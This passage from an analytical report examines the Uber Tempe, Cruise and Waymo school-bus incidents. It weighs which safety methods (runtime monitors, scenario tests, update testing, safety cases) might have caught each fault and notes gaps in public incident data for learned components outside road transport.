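| Ford | Did not respond to stationary vehicles | Allowed excessive speed | Drivers did not react, and one had been drinking | Sold a system with weak driver monitoring |

In December 2025, Waymo told Axios that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools as the Texas authorities had asked (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By contrast, in its 2026 recalls it restricted where or when its cars could operate while it developed a fix. Those recalls covered software that could let cars drive into flooded roads, according to NHTSA, or into closed freeway construction zones.

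### Which methods could have caught them?

The NTSB itself concluded that disabling the Volvo's emergency brake without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. That brake was in effect a runtime monitor with its own sensors, so the Tempe crash is good evidence for having such a monitor. The other judgements here are inferences, except where Koopman made them.

More training images of people pushing bicycles at night might have made Uber's classifications more consistent. But requiring the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed would have helped with any object the network classified inconsistently. Engineers could have tested this requirement with one simulated pedestrian.

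A scenario test would probably have exposed the same fault. Uber trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, but its software did not consider that a pedestrian might intend to jaywalk. Its fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its drivers regularly encountered jaywalkers. The company therefore had the relevant experience but did not turn it into a requirement.

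The Cruise crash would have been harder to anticipate. Staff later called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical", and a test catalogue they wrote would probably have omitted it. They could have written a more general test, with a person under the car after any collision, without imagining how the person got there.

A monitor that triggered the robotaxi's fallback would not have helped, because the fallback was to pull over. Koopman recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until the system has located everyone nearby. Waiting would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic, and Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced Cruise's design.

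For Waymo, the most relevant method is update testing. Engineers could have run the old and new versions on recordings of stopped school buses and reviewed every case in which only the new version drove on. Waymo has not published enough about its tests to show whether it did this. A collision monitor would not have intervened if the road ahead was clear. A separate rule to stay stopped while the lights flashed could have worked, but only if the car recognised the lights, and its recognition of them was uncertain on January 12.

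A better safety case might have helped Uber most. It would have had to include the claim that the safety driver would intervene in time, and the company's own video could have refuted that claim. But Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, so it's unclear who would have checked the video.

### Why the crashes cannot rank the methods

Each accident happened only because several things went wrong. The woman in Tempe would probably have survived if the software had kept its record of her path, if the Volvo's automatic braking had been on, or if the driver had been watching the road. Counting the crashes each method would have prevented therefore does not show which method is best, because the same death would be counted for all three safeguards.

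Investigations also begin with failures. When a monitor stops a car in time, there is usually no public report. Hindsight makes scenario testing look stronger than it is, because writing a test for a woman thrown from one lane into another is easy now. In 2022, testers would have had to pick that scenario from thousands of other unlikely ones. A fair comparison of the methods would need similar fleets with and without each one, or at least records of how often each safeguard intervened correctly and incorrectly.

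### What public incident data leave out

NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, so a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anything may never appear in those reports. Austin could count these violations because its buses carry cameras, but a district without cameras might miss them all. According to KTVZ, manufacturers also often cannot properly report crashes involving driver-assistance systems, because no federal rule requires these systems to record data during a crash.

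There seems to be no public accident record for learned components in factories, ports, buildings or power grids that is comparable to the one for road transport. American employers must report deaths and severe injuries at work, but those reports are not designed to show whether a trained network chose the machine's action. They also lack the software version, the number of hours the machine had operated safely and any earlier interventions by a monitor. Investigators examine aviation accidents thoroughly, but aviation has few learned components in service.

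The lack of known accidents in these industries is therefore weak evidence of safety. If driverless tractors injured two people at a port, an outsider might not be able to find out whether the tractors had run for 10,000 hours or a million, or whether the network had failed to detect either person.
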